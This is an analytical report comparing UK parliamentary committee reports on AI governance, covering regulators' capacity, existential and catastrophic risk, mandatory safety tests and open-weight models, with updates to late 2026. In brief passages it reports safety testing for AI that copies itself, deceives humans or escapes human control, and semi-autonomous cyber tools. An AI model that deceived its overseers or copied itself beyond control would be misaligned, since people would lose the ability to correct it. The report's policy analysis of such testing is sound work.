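# The Commons and Lords committee reports on AI, 2023–2024: where they agreed and where they differed

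## The two committees and the case each made

In 2023 and 2024, two committees of the UK Parliament published reports on how the country should govern artificial intelligence. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), on 31 August. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) on 2 February. The Commons committee then closed its inquiry with a final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 28 May. Both committees were judging the same government policy, but their criticisms were nearly opposite. The MPs at first worried that ministers were regulating too slowly, while the peers thought ministers had become too preoccupied with safety.

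Both are select committees, cross-party groups of MPs or peers that take evidence, question ministers and make recommendations. They cannot change the law or instruct a department. The government is expected to respond to their reports but need not accept anything in them. Ministers had two months to respond to the peers, as the legal scholar Antoniou (2024) noted in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*. Such deadlines can slip, and UK Parliament's inquiry page, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, dates the government's response to the Commons interim report eleven weeks after the report.

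Greg Clark, a Conservative MP, chaired the Commons committee, which scrutinises the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had six Conservative members, four Labour and one from the Scottish National Party. Eight of the eleven attended the meeting on 19 July 2023 that approved the interim report, and the minutes record no dissent. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative peer, chaired the thirteen-member Lords committee, whose standing remit is the media, digital and creative industries. Several of its members had ties to those industries. Lord Hall of Birkenhead chaired an orchestra, and Baroness Wheatcroft chaired an oversight committee at the *Financial Times*. The committee's remit and its members' ties probably help explain why the peers gave copyright its own chapter.

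### The White Paper

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a White Paper, a formal statement of intended policy, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators, of which the UK has about 90, would apply five principles in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
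- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it put right

The plan was to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. The medicines regulator would deal with an AI diagnostic tool, for instance, and the financial regulator with an AI trading system. To keep 90 regulators from taking different approaches, a set of "central functions" inside government would monitor the system, assess risks across the economy and help regulators coordinate. Ministers allowed a year or more to deliver a first version of these functions. They also expected to give regulators a legal duty later to take account of the principles. The White Paper did not cover copyright, computing power or skills.

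Both committees supported the sector-by-sector approach. The MPs called it a sensible starting point because a new regulator takes time to build. But both committees doubted that the regulators could handle the work.

The Lords committee wrote to ten regulators and found that their capacity varied widely. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with discrimination by AI systems, had no data scientists or AI governance specialists. In November 2023, eight months after the White Paper, witnesses from the regulators still did not know what form the central functions would take. The department put the central functions' staff at 23.

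The MPs reached the same conclusion by looking at funding. In their final report, they called the £10 million that ministers had promised regulators "clearly insufficient". Split evenly among the 14 regulators that the government had asked for AI plans, it comes to roughly £700,000 each. This shared complaint is the best supported in either inquiry, because so much of the evidence came from the regulators themselves.

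### The Commons committee's case

Clark's committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its remit covered the effects of AI across society and the economy, whether and how to regulate AI, and the government's plans. By the time of its interim report, the committee had published over 100 written submissions and heard 24 witnesses, including a science teacher, the head of the actors' union Equity and the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence.

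However, half of those witnesses testified before the White Paper was published, and another four on the day it came out. The favourable remarks from Google and Microsoft that the committee quoted as industry support date from 22 February 2023, five weeks before publication, so they show support for regulation by principles but not for the actual text. The committee had partly addressed this problem by its final report, by which time it had heard from 33 witnesses, including ministers, and members had visited Boston, Washington and Brussels.

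The core of the interim report is a list of twelve problems that any system of AI governance would have to address, the Twelve Challenges:

1. **Bias:** AI can introduce or perpetuate prejudices that society finds unacceptable.
2. **Privacy:** AI can identify people and exploit their personal data in ways the public does not want.
3. **Misrepresentation:** people can use AI to fake someone's behaviour, opinions or character.
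4. **Access to data:** the most powerful AI needs very large datasets, and few organisations hold them.
5. **Access to compute:** it also needs computing power on a scale available to few.
6. **Black box:** some systems cannot explain why they produce a particular result.
7. **Open source:** open code may help transparency and innovation, while private code may concentrate market power but make harms easier to regulate.
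8. **Intellectual property and copyright:** some AI draws on other people's work, and policy must establish and enforce their rights.
9. **Liability:** when a third party does harm with AI, policy must settle whether its developer or provider is answerable.
10. **Employment:** AI will disrupt jobs, and policymakers must anticipate and manage the disruption.
11. **International coordination:** AI is a global technology, so countries must develop the rules together.
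12. **Existential:** some people see AI as a major threat to human life, and if they could be right, governance must protect national security.

The committee did not rank the twelve challenges, and in August 2023 it mostly did not try to solve them. Its chapter on them sets out conflicting testimony and ends with one recommendation, that the government address all twelve.

The committee's handling of evidence on live facial recognition, where police cameras match passing faces against a watchlist, is typical. The Metropolitan Police reported six deployments in 2023, with four correct alerts, no false ones and two arrests. A scientist from the National Physical Laboratory, which had tested the software, told the MPs that the software began to show bias against Black people when operators set the matching threshold low. He or she believed that the force did not use such settings, but the campaign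 group Big Brother Watch had claimed that it often did in 2017 and 2018. The committee reported this evidence without drawing a conclusion from it. It admitted that the best responses to the Challenges were not always obvious yet.

The Commons committee's firmer argument was that the White Paper's approach was "already risking falling behind the pace of development of AI". The MPs had in mind social media, which had spread for some 20 years before serious attempts to limit its harms. The Online Safety Bill was still going through Parliament as they wrote. They preferred the example of embryology, which Britain had regulated with more success after the Warnock Report of 1984.

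The committee also feared that Britain could fall behind other governments. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a law that sorts uses of AI by risk and bans some outright, and US senators were preparing proposals. The first laws passed might become the default for everyone, "even if they are less effective than what the UK can offer". With a general election approaching, new law was unlikely before late 2025 if ministers missed the parliamentary session that began in November 2023, so the committee asked for a narrow AI Bill in that session.

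One half of this argument is stronger than the other. Many witnesses said that the technology had surprised them, including Sir Patrick Vallance, until recently the government's chief scientific adviser. But the committee cited only one written submission, from an association concerned with law and technology, for its prediction that Brussels and Washington would set the world's standards. Its industry witnesses did not admire the European draft, and Microsoft's Hugh Milward called it "a model of how not to do it". The MPs argued for acting early, but their evidence gave little indication of how much that would help.

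By the final report, the committee was less worried about this. It accepted that the size of the American and European markets might still make their rules the default, but thought that Britain was entitled to its own approach and had shown that it could have influence.

The committee sent its final report to print on 23 May 2024, the day after Sunak called a general election, and addressed it to whoever would govern next. The MPs wrote that all twelve Challenges still applied, and this time they proposed a solution to each. They called these solutions a "starter for ten", a British quiz-show phrase for an opening attempt. On bias, they wanted independent testing before deployment and regular published figures on bias in AI outputs, much as companies report their gender pay gaps.

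The committee's position on two of the Challenges changed in substance. In 2023 it quoted the computer scientist Sir Nigel Shadbolt, who called it "a counsel of despair" to assume that future AI must be a black box. In 2024 it accepted that some models will stay unexplainable and proposed testing their outputs instead. It had also said that governing AI must be an international undertaking, but by 2024 it doubted that a global regime was realistic or even desirable.

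### The Lords committee's case

The Lords committee opened a narrower inquiry on 7 July 2023 into large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language. It asked what Britain needed to do about them over the next three years. The committee chose these models as a fairly contained case study of generative AI, and said it wanted to build on the existing literature without repeating it.

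The peers heard 41 witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was their specialist adviser. Model developers were much better represented than in the first phase of the Commons inquiry. Meta, Google DeepMind, Cohere and Stability AI all sent witnesses, as did Microsoft, four regulators and the government. Only four people gave oral evidence both to the peers and to the MPs' first round of hearings.

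The peers framed their subject as a "Goldilocks problem" of intervening neither too early nor too late. A government that intervenes too early may produce something like the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of each motor vehicle with a red flag. One that waits too long repeats the delay over seatbelts, which date from 1885 but which British drivers did not have to wear until 1983. Policymakers have to judge the timing with little idea of where the market is going.

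The two stories support opposite conclusions, so they cannot show which mistake a particular government is making. The committee therefore looked at what ministers had done during 2023. In March they announced a taskforce to build British capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In April they gave it £100 million and a brief that included encouraging adoption. In June Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety, and the investor Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair. On 7 July, the day the Lords inquiry opened, the department announced that it had disbanded the AI Council, an expert body set up in 2019 to support the growth and use of AI.

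In September the taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an advisory board drawn partly from national security. That month the government also disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In November, at the summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, while its earlier work on public-sector adoption stayed in the department. The committee saw these changes as a shift from balancing innovation against risk to focusing primarily on safety.

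Some witnesses agreed, including Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, who said that the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks while skills and industry adoption slipped. Others disagreed. Dame Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, said that the work remained balanced even if the rhetoric had changed. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, conceded that the tone had shifted back and forth, but said that ministers had closed the advisory bodies for the sake of agility. Hogarth defended dealing with the urgent national security questions first and thinking about opportunities afterwards.

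The committee's own figures do not fully support its charge. The Safety Institute had £100 million for two years and about £400 million to the end of the decade. Over the same months the government announced £1.4 billion for supercomputing and AI research facilities, which suggests that it had not lost interest in innovation. The charge is more convincing as a claim about ministers' attention. They built a safety institute within months, while the central functions on which their own White Paper depended were still unclear to the regulators. The peers attributed this slowness to "prioritisation choices", which seems fair.

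To "rebalance", they wanted a more positive account of what language models could do, funding for responsible innovation, and ethicists and social scientists among the Safety Institute's advisers. They warned that Britain could otherwise come to depend on a few foreign technology firms. They also argued that safety required this rebalancing, because a country that does not build or test models will struggle to find people who understand them and will have less influence when others set standards.

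The peers still took risk seriously, and wanted faster action on near-term dangers such as cyber attacks, disinformation and discrimination. They objected to what they called "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety", and ranked the most extreme dangers well below the immediate ones.

### Why the reports are hard to compare

The Bletchley Park summit, which strongly influenced the Lords report, took place on 1 and 2 November 2023, two months after the Commons interim report. When the MPs warned in that report that governance was falling behind, there was no Safety Institute and the summit was still only a plan, which they welcomed and hoped would address their Challenges. The peers were responding to what came of it. This difference in timing explains much of the apparent disagreement between the MPs' view that the government was too slow and the peers' view that it was too focused on safety.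 It is often fairer to compare the Lords report with the Commons final report, though the peers were still at a disadvantage. The government published its full response to the White Paper consultation on 6 February 2024, four days after the Lords report, and the MPs had more than three months to study it before their final report.

Differences in scope make the reports harder to compare, especially on legislation. The Lords committee considered a major new law aimed solely at language models and advised against one for the time being. It left wider legislation on AI governance outside its inquiry and, in a footnote, referred readers to two earlier parliamentary reports on that subject. One was the Commons interim report, in which the MPs had called for an AI Bill.

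## Existential and catastrophic risk, and the testing of powerful models

Neither committee thought AI was about to wipe out humanity, and both wanted regulators to concentrate on present harms. The Lords committee was more dismissive, calling worries about existential risk "exaggerated", yet it asked for much tougher powers over the companies that build the most capable models, including a power to stop a release. The Commons committee said existential risk should not be ignored, but asked mainly for information.

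### The Commons committee's twelfth challenge

The last challenge in the interim report of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was that governance must protect national security if AI could be a major threat to human life. The MPs did not say whether AI was such a threat, but their condition is easy to meet because the threat need only be possible. Protecting national security would address only part of the danger, since national security bodies exist to stop hostile states and terrorists, and some of the people the committee quoted were afraid of the AI itself.

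The Commons committee cited Ian Hogarth, who wrote in the *Financial Times* in April 2023, two months before becoming chair of the government's taskforce, that "God-like AI" might bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". It then cited Matt Clifford, a government adviser on AI, as saying that such a prospect would soon be realistic. Clifford had in fact described a smaller danger, that models within two years could "kill many humans, not all humans". The MPs did not distinguish between these two dangers, but the Lords committee later judged them separately, calling the first existential and the second catastrophic.

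Jess Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience think tank, and the Cambridge researcher Richard Moulange described dangers short of extinction in written evidence to the MPs. They said AI might help someone develop new biological or chemical weapons, cause a conflict to escalate by accident, or weaken nuclear deterrence. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, thought that predictions of extinction could come true and suggested the international controls on nuclear weapons as a model. His co-researcher Michael Cohen argued that countries would have no reason to race if they all understood the danger, just as none would race to a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" if they all knew that pressing it would kill everyone. The argument depends on everyone believing the warning, and the committee noted that such an understanding, backed by inspections,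 would be hard to reach.

The committee drew the sceptical view from comments in the press. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, had said that focusing on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a human across most tasks, "takes the oxygen out of the room" for other discussions. Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, had suggested that "if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is". Neither gave evidence to the inquiry, so the MPs could not ask them for their reasons. Pineau's remark is also about the debate's effect on other discussions, and does not show that the risk is small.

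Elsewhere in the interim report the MPs were more definite, writing that people should not view AI as something that "creates sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". They said it was like other technologies in that humans give it instructions and use its output. This fits badly with the twelfth challenge, because if AI can neither improve itself nor act independently, nobody can lose control of it, and the only danger left is misuse. The passage was a fair enough description of ChatGPT in the summer of 2023, but a poor guide to what governments should prepare for. In May 2024 the same committee reported that the AI Safety Institute would test whether AI systems could copy themselves, deceive humans and "create more powerful AI models".

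The MPs also rejected calls to pause the development of some kinds of AI while regulation caught up, saying they were "unconvinced that such a pause is deliverable". Their objection was about feasibility and left open whether a pause would be a good idea if governments could agree on one. They urged ministers to speed up regulation instead.

In its final report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that existential risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored". It thought the White Paper's description, "high impact but low probability", appeared to be accurate, but gave little support for "low probability". Just before endorsing the description, it quoted a scientific report prepared for the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, which found no consensus among experts about how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might happen.

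Their division of labour was more useful. Regulators would concentrate on "here-and-now impacts", while the national security services, with the Safety Institute's support, would take primary responsibility for existential risk. If the danger began to look more acute, governments would discuss their response at international meetings such as the AI summits. The division of labour partly answers Pineau's complaint, because the regulator checking recruitment software for bias would not also have to watch for a loss of human control.

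### The Lords committee's scale of harm

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found little consistency in how people described AI risks, so it borrowed a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of emergencies Britain might face.

| Level | Economic cost | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1–8 | 1–17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
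| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The WannaCry cyber attack of 2017 affected 30 per cent of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, which puts it in the scale's "limited" category for cost. A catastrophic attack would have to cost more than a hundred times as much. The scale measures the size of an event but not its likelihood, and it leaves out existential risk, which the committee defined as a global threat to human life.

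The peers expected security harms in the three years to early 2027 to be mostly minor to moderate, with language models helping criminals and hostile states do what they already did. Lyric Jain, who ran a firm that counters disinformation, estimated that Russia's online campaign during the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now generate comparable material for $1,000. Jain also said that the models' safeguards were blocking only 15 per cent of disinformation-related prompts. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group told the committee that the models made cyber attacks more efficient and easier for newcomers, but did not transform attackers' capabilities.

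The committee then described three ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe:

- **Biological or chemical release:** a model helps someone make and spread a dangerous agent. Researchers had already shown that models could identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic and explain how to engineer them, though an attacker would still need some expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities.
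- **Destructive cyber tools:** future models carry out advanced attacks semi-autonomously, perhaps improving and copying themselves. The committee thought that this capability did not yet exist but that its components were developing.
- **Infrastructure failure:** a model connected to the power or water supply, or to a military system, suddenly fails, and engineers cannot work out why.

The Lords committee concluded that a catastrophe was "not likely within three years" but that nobody could rule one out. Three of the five written submissions it cited for this view came from companies building the models: Microsoft, Google with Google DeepMind, and OpenAI. The committee had warned that some organisations might have an interest in playing risk up or down.

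The peers first described a catastrophe as involving over 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" more than £10 billion in damage, but their forecast is about thousands of deaths *and* tens of billions of pounds in damage. A cyber attack that cost £20 billion and killed nobody would therefore fit the first description without contradicting the forecast.

A bigger weakness, which the committee admitted, was that nobody had agreed on the warning signs of a catastrophe. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said scientists understood the warning signs for pandemics but had not yet spelled them out for the worst AI risks. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, contrasted language models with aviation software, which engineers design so that they can find faults quickly. They had found the bug behind a 2014 British air traffic control failure within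 45 minutes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the nuclear industry had to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure was, which AI developers could not do.

The peers called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the routes to catastrophe and their warning signs. They added that there was "no cause for panic". Parallel Parliament's record of the Lords debate, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, shows that Lord Strasburger was not reassured. His reaction is reasonable, because if nobody knows what the signs of an approaching catastrophe would look like, not seeing any is weak evidence that no catastrophe is coming.

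### What "highly likely" leaves open

The peers sounded more certain about existential risk. They said it was "almost certain" that no such risk would materialise within three years and "highly likely" that none would within ten. British intelligence analysts give these phrases fixed meanings on a scale called the probability yardstick. "Almost certain" means a probability of 95 per cent or more, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent, and a "remote chance" is 5 per cent or less.

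If the committee was using this scale, it left open a chance of global disaster of up to 5 per cent within three years and roughly 10 to 20 per cent within ten. Worry about a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster would not be exaggerated. That the committee was using the scale is an inference, because its chapter on risk uses all three phrases but does not mention the scale.

The third phrase, a "remote chance" of existential risks materialising, suggests that the peers were using the words loosely. They gave it no time limit. On the yardstick it means 5 per cent at most, so the risk within ten years cannot be higher than that. They probably meant that disaster within a decade was very improbable. If so, their forecast does not correspond to a definite number, and an official who knows the yardstick could take the ten-year risk to be at least twice as large as they intended.

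The evidence did not settle the matter either. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from language models, and researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute said that current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those such a risk would require. Russell agreed that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence, but called them "a piece of the puzzle". They could not make and carry out long-term plans, and Russell could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix such shortcomings. The committee also cited surveys that gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035. Human-level AI would not necessarily lead to extinction, but these sources give little basis for a confident forecast about a whole decade.

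The peers' summary calls concerns about existential risk "exaggerated", which is harsher than the chapter it summarises. The chapter expresses a hope that these concerns will decline as understanding grows, and says that the government has a duty to "monitor all eventualities". UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future*, a web page for general readers, says "A robot apocalypse is not likely", which is blunter still.

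Even a very small chance of extinction is hard to dismiss as a distraction. The committee cited an estimate of more than seven billion deaths for the worst biological disaster. A one-in-a-thousand chance of seven billion deaths is equivalent to an average of seven million deaths, which is 7,000 times the threshold for a catastrophe in the committee's table.

A good objection to this arithmetic is that the one-in-a-thousand figure is made up. If policymakers accepted such sums without question, anyone could take over the agenda by describing a terrible enough disaster. Governments should base their decisions on how much an extra pound or official would reduce the risk. In early 2024 it was hard to say what ministers could usefully do about systems that did not exist, while fraud and abuse imagery were already causing harm.

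But the safety tests, monitoring for warning signs and power to stop the release of a dangerous model that the Lords committee had identified would help against a loss of human control as well as against a terrorist with a pathogen. The committee favoured acting early on catastrophe because it was unlikely but nobody could rule it out or see it coming, and the same reasoning applies to existential risk. To support the claim that existential worries were a distraction, the committee cited a lawyer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a company called Kairoi. Its chapter on risk gives no example of work on immediate harms that had lost money or staff because of those worries. The slow start of the White Paper's central functions might be one, but the committee did not make that connection there.

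### Compulsory tests or voluntary access

The Lords committee made the strongest proposal in either inquiry. It asked the government to develop mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact models". Developers would be expected to share the results. The government could then suspend a model's release or make a company follow safety recommendations. If a model already in use posed a credible threat to public safety, ministers could order a recall or tell websites to take it down.

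At the time, Britain relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. In June 2023 Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give early access to their models for safety research, and more companies promised to cooperate at the Bletchley Park summit that November. The Lords committee thought it "naïve to believe voluntary agreements will suffice in the long-term". The turmoil over OpenAI's leadership in late 2023 had shown that the people who made such promises could suddenly lose their positions. The government had no testing agreements with Chinese companies. If a developer released a dangerous model anyway, it was unclear what the law would allow ministers to do.

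These are good reasons for legal powers, but the tests were less ready. McLean told the same inquiry that no AI tests yet came close to even the first stage of a medical trial. Adriano Koshiyama, who ran an AI auditing firm, said it would be hard to agree on what counted as a pass. The peers accepted that choosing which models to test would also be difficult. Capability is the best guide to danger but the hardest to measure, while size, computing power and cost are easy to measure but predict danger imperfectly. They left the Safety Institute to work out a combination of these measures with industry, regulators and civil society. A minister with the power to block a release but no reliable test would have to act on judgement, and would probably face a challenge from the company.

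The MPs' final report, nearly four months later, raised the more basic problem that the Institute might not have access to the models at all. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, did not confirm in the Commons which models the Institute would test. In May the Institute published results for five models, all already public.

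The Commons committee asked the government to say which models the Institute had tested before release, what it had found, and whether developers had made changes or refused to. It also wanted ministers to name any company that had denied access and report its reasons. The MPs did not ask for a power to compel access. They wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments failed, to publish its criteria for legislating, and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether those criteria had been met.

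The MPs' proposal is in effect a plan in stages, in which Parliament would use a published list of refusals to judge whether the voluntary system was working before deciding whether to legislate. This is easier to defend than creating new powers before reliable tests exist, but it is slow, because a new law takes many months and the peers were worried about the "sudden emergence of dangerous capabilities". The two proposals would have worked better together, with the MPs' disclosures starting at once and the peers' powers held in reserve.

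Ministers accepted neither in full. In the government's response to the peers, dated 17 April 2024, Donelan (2024) agreed that binding rules for the developers of the most powerful systems "may be required", but would not rush to legislate before the evidence on risks was clearer. In a second letter, on 16 May, Donelan (2024) stressed that the Institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". That left open who would use the powers the peers had proposed.

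Labour won the general election in July 2024. When the Lords debated the report that November, Baroness Stowell still wanted safety requirements for the riskiest and most capable models, citing the pace of Chinese progress, but said that "the key thing here is proportionality", according to Parallel Parliament. In its January 2025 reply to the MPs, the new government promised to put the Safety Institute on a statutory footing, as SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* explains. This was meant to strengthen the Institute's voluntary work with developers, so it fell well short of mandatory tests.

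The Institute, now the AI Security Institute, has since gained better access to at least some models. In 2026 it tested two of OpenAI's most capable models with their safeguards switched off, which would be hard to do without the company's help. This access eases the MPs' worry, but the peers' question about what happens when a company refuses testing or releases a model that has failed a test remains open.

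### The forecasts in December 2026

The peers' three-year forecast period ends in February 2027. With about two months to go, no known AI-enabled disaster in Britain has come close to the level their table classes as catastrophic, so the forecast looks likely to hold. This is only mild evidence of good judgement, because an event with a one-in-five chance usually doesn't happen either. The AI capabilities on which the peers based their forecast have since changed a great deal.

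The change is clearest in cyber attacks, where Anley's description of efficiency without game-changing leaps no longer fits. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The median cost for the newer model was $168. No model had beaten even the Institute's small and weakly defended test network until April. The December test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so it does not show that they could bring down a well-guarded bank.

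The evidence on biology is more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, which supports the peers' point that an attacker would still need expertise and facilities. However, the trial used models from mid-2025. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that newer model as having reached the company's risk threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons.

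Long autonomous tasks bear most directly on existential risk, because Russell had named long-term planning as a missing ability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the testing organisation METR estimated the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR found it doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. Completing a day's programming is still very different from overcoming human resistance, but the gap Russell described is closing much faster than a 20-year timescale would suggest.

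The MPs' denial that AI could improve itself now looks like the weakest of the committees' judgements. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The peers' ten-year forecast runs until early 2034, and they made it when AI systems did almost none of this work.

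## Open models and regulatory capture

The Lords committee wanted ministers to be able to order the recall of a dangerous AI model. A recall can't work once a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, because anyone can copy and alter the model and nobody can get the copies back. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can still fix or withdraw the model, but a few companies then control a technology that everyone else has to rent.

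Both committees recognised this dilemma, and neither wanted the government to side with open or closed models. They differed more over regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve a few firms instead of the public. The MPs gave it one sentence in their interim report, while the peers spent half a chapter on it and the related problem of conflicts of interest.

### Open or proprietary code

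The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee treated the issue in its interim report as a choice between open and proprietary code. It cited the Tony Blair Institute's argument for openness, that open-source innovation "underpins the entire Internet". Creative Commons, which promotes free licensing, wanted the ability to build AI to be widely shared. Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, thought health authorities should encourage open platforms where sensitive patient data is involved, because outsiders can inspect and test such platforms.

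The committee's main example on the other side was OpenAI, which had withheld the size, training data and methods of its GPT-4 model, citing "the competitive landscape and safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, expected that it would one day be "quite easy" to do great harm with such models. The two reasons are hard to separate, because keeping a model secret from criminals also keeps it secret from competitors. The MPs did not choose between the two sides.

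Their focus on code also missed part of the problem, because someone who has only the code must still pay to train the model, while someone who has the weights can use it straight away. By the final report the MPs had widened the question to include weights and training data, and had noticed that openness is a matter of degree. Meta let people download its Llama models but did not let them use Llama to train other generative models. App developers with more than 700 million monthly users needed a licence, which Meta could refuse.

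The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in that final report that the question was whether the market was "sufficiently diverse and competitive", not whether models should be open or closed. It thought a healthy market would offer both, and that public bodies should buy whichever suited the task. It cited the amount of investment in developers of all types as evidence that the market was already diverse.

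Investment is weak evidence of competition, because investors can also put money into a market that a few firms dominate. In the same report, the MPs warned that a small group of leading developers might come to dominate, "arguably" at the expense of competition. They wanted the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to counter abuses of market power with fines or changes to proposed mergers.

Competition also addresses only half of the dilemma. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse imagery online, told the MPs that offenders were generating such images with AI tools, most of them open-source. It wanted more regulatory oversight of open models and their training data before release. A more diverse market would not stop this abuse, and might give offenders more tools to choose from. The MPs reported the foundation's proposal but did not adopt it, and asked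 ministers only how they would ensure that police and regulators had enough resources.

### From closed to open release

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee used the term "open access" because people disagree about what counts as open source. It also borrowed a scale of how openly developers release their models from Irene Solaiman, who gave evidence to the inquiry as policy director of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models.

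| Type of release | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access | PaLM (Google), Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens in steps | GPT-2 (OpenAI), Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own service | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI), Midjourney |
| Cloud-based | A connection between their software and the model | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
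| Downloadable | A copy of the model | OPT (Meta), Craiyon |
| Fully open | A copy, with much more of the code and data behind it | BLOOM (BigScience), GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

The more open a model is, the more of the developer's work outsiders can check, but the less control the developer has over risk. The step that affects safety most is from cloud-based to downloadable, because until then the developer can still watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off.

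Publishing a model's weights makes it hard to write one rule for all developers. A company can comply with a duty to cut off dangerous users if it runs its model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights. Exempting open models would create a different problem, and the picture agency Getty Images warned the Lords committee about "gaps in the fabric of regulations".

The Lords committee wanted the government to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, without favouring open or closed models. It said new rules should not stifle low-risk open providers, and that the government should work with the Competition and Markets Authority to keep competition under close review.

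The wording closely follows a request from Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes open models. Brooks wanted "open innovation and competition in AI" to be an explicit objective, and blamed past inaction for leaving "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". The peers left out "open innovation", which made the aim more neutral. They also had support from the CMA, which had no commercial interest in the matter and had concluded that a good market would need both open and closed models at the frontier.

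The committee's argument about Britain's industry is less convincing. It said the country had "particular strengths in mid-tier businesses", but its chart of 3,170 AI companies shows that 60 per cent were micro-businesses, 28 per cent small and only 8 per cent medium-sized. If "mid-tier" refers to size, the chart does not support the claim, though it still supports the recommendation, because very small firms are the least able to train their own large models and gain the most from one they can download.

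On security, the peers thought that banning highly capable open models would be "disproportionate and likely ineffective", because many would be hosted overseas, beyond the reach of British regulators, and some already took only six hours and a few hundred dollars to train. The cost figure is a little misleading because the committee's example, Koala, was a customised version of a model that Meta had already trained at far greater expense. Regulating the few companies able to train leading models might therefore achieve more than the figure suggests, at least if other countries did the same.

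The peers thought closed models were unsafe too, because hackers, spies or disgruntled employees could leak them. They asked the AI Safety Institute to find ways of identifying and tracking models after release, set standards for documentation, and review when it was safe to publish code, weights and training data. The review mattered most, because no one can recall a dangerous model after its release, even if they can track it.

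In the government's April 2024 response, Donelan agreed that open models would help competition and innovation, and promised that any rules for highly capable models would try to spare valuable open-source work. Officials were improving open models for use in government. The following month, Donelan said the Institute would consider both open and closed systems. Neither reply committed the Institute to the tracking system or the review.

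### The forecast about open models

The peers predicted that open models would spread over the three years to early 2027 but were unlikely to overtake the best closed models across a range of tests. Both predictions have held up. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) cites a capability index on which the top four models on 1 September were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla supports open technology, so it had no obvious reason to understate open models' performance.

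Open models have also spread into serious commercial use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that recent open models could do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They reported that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

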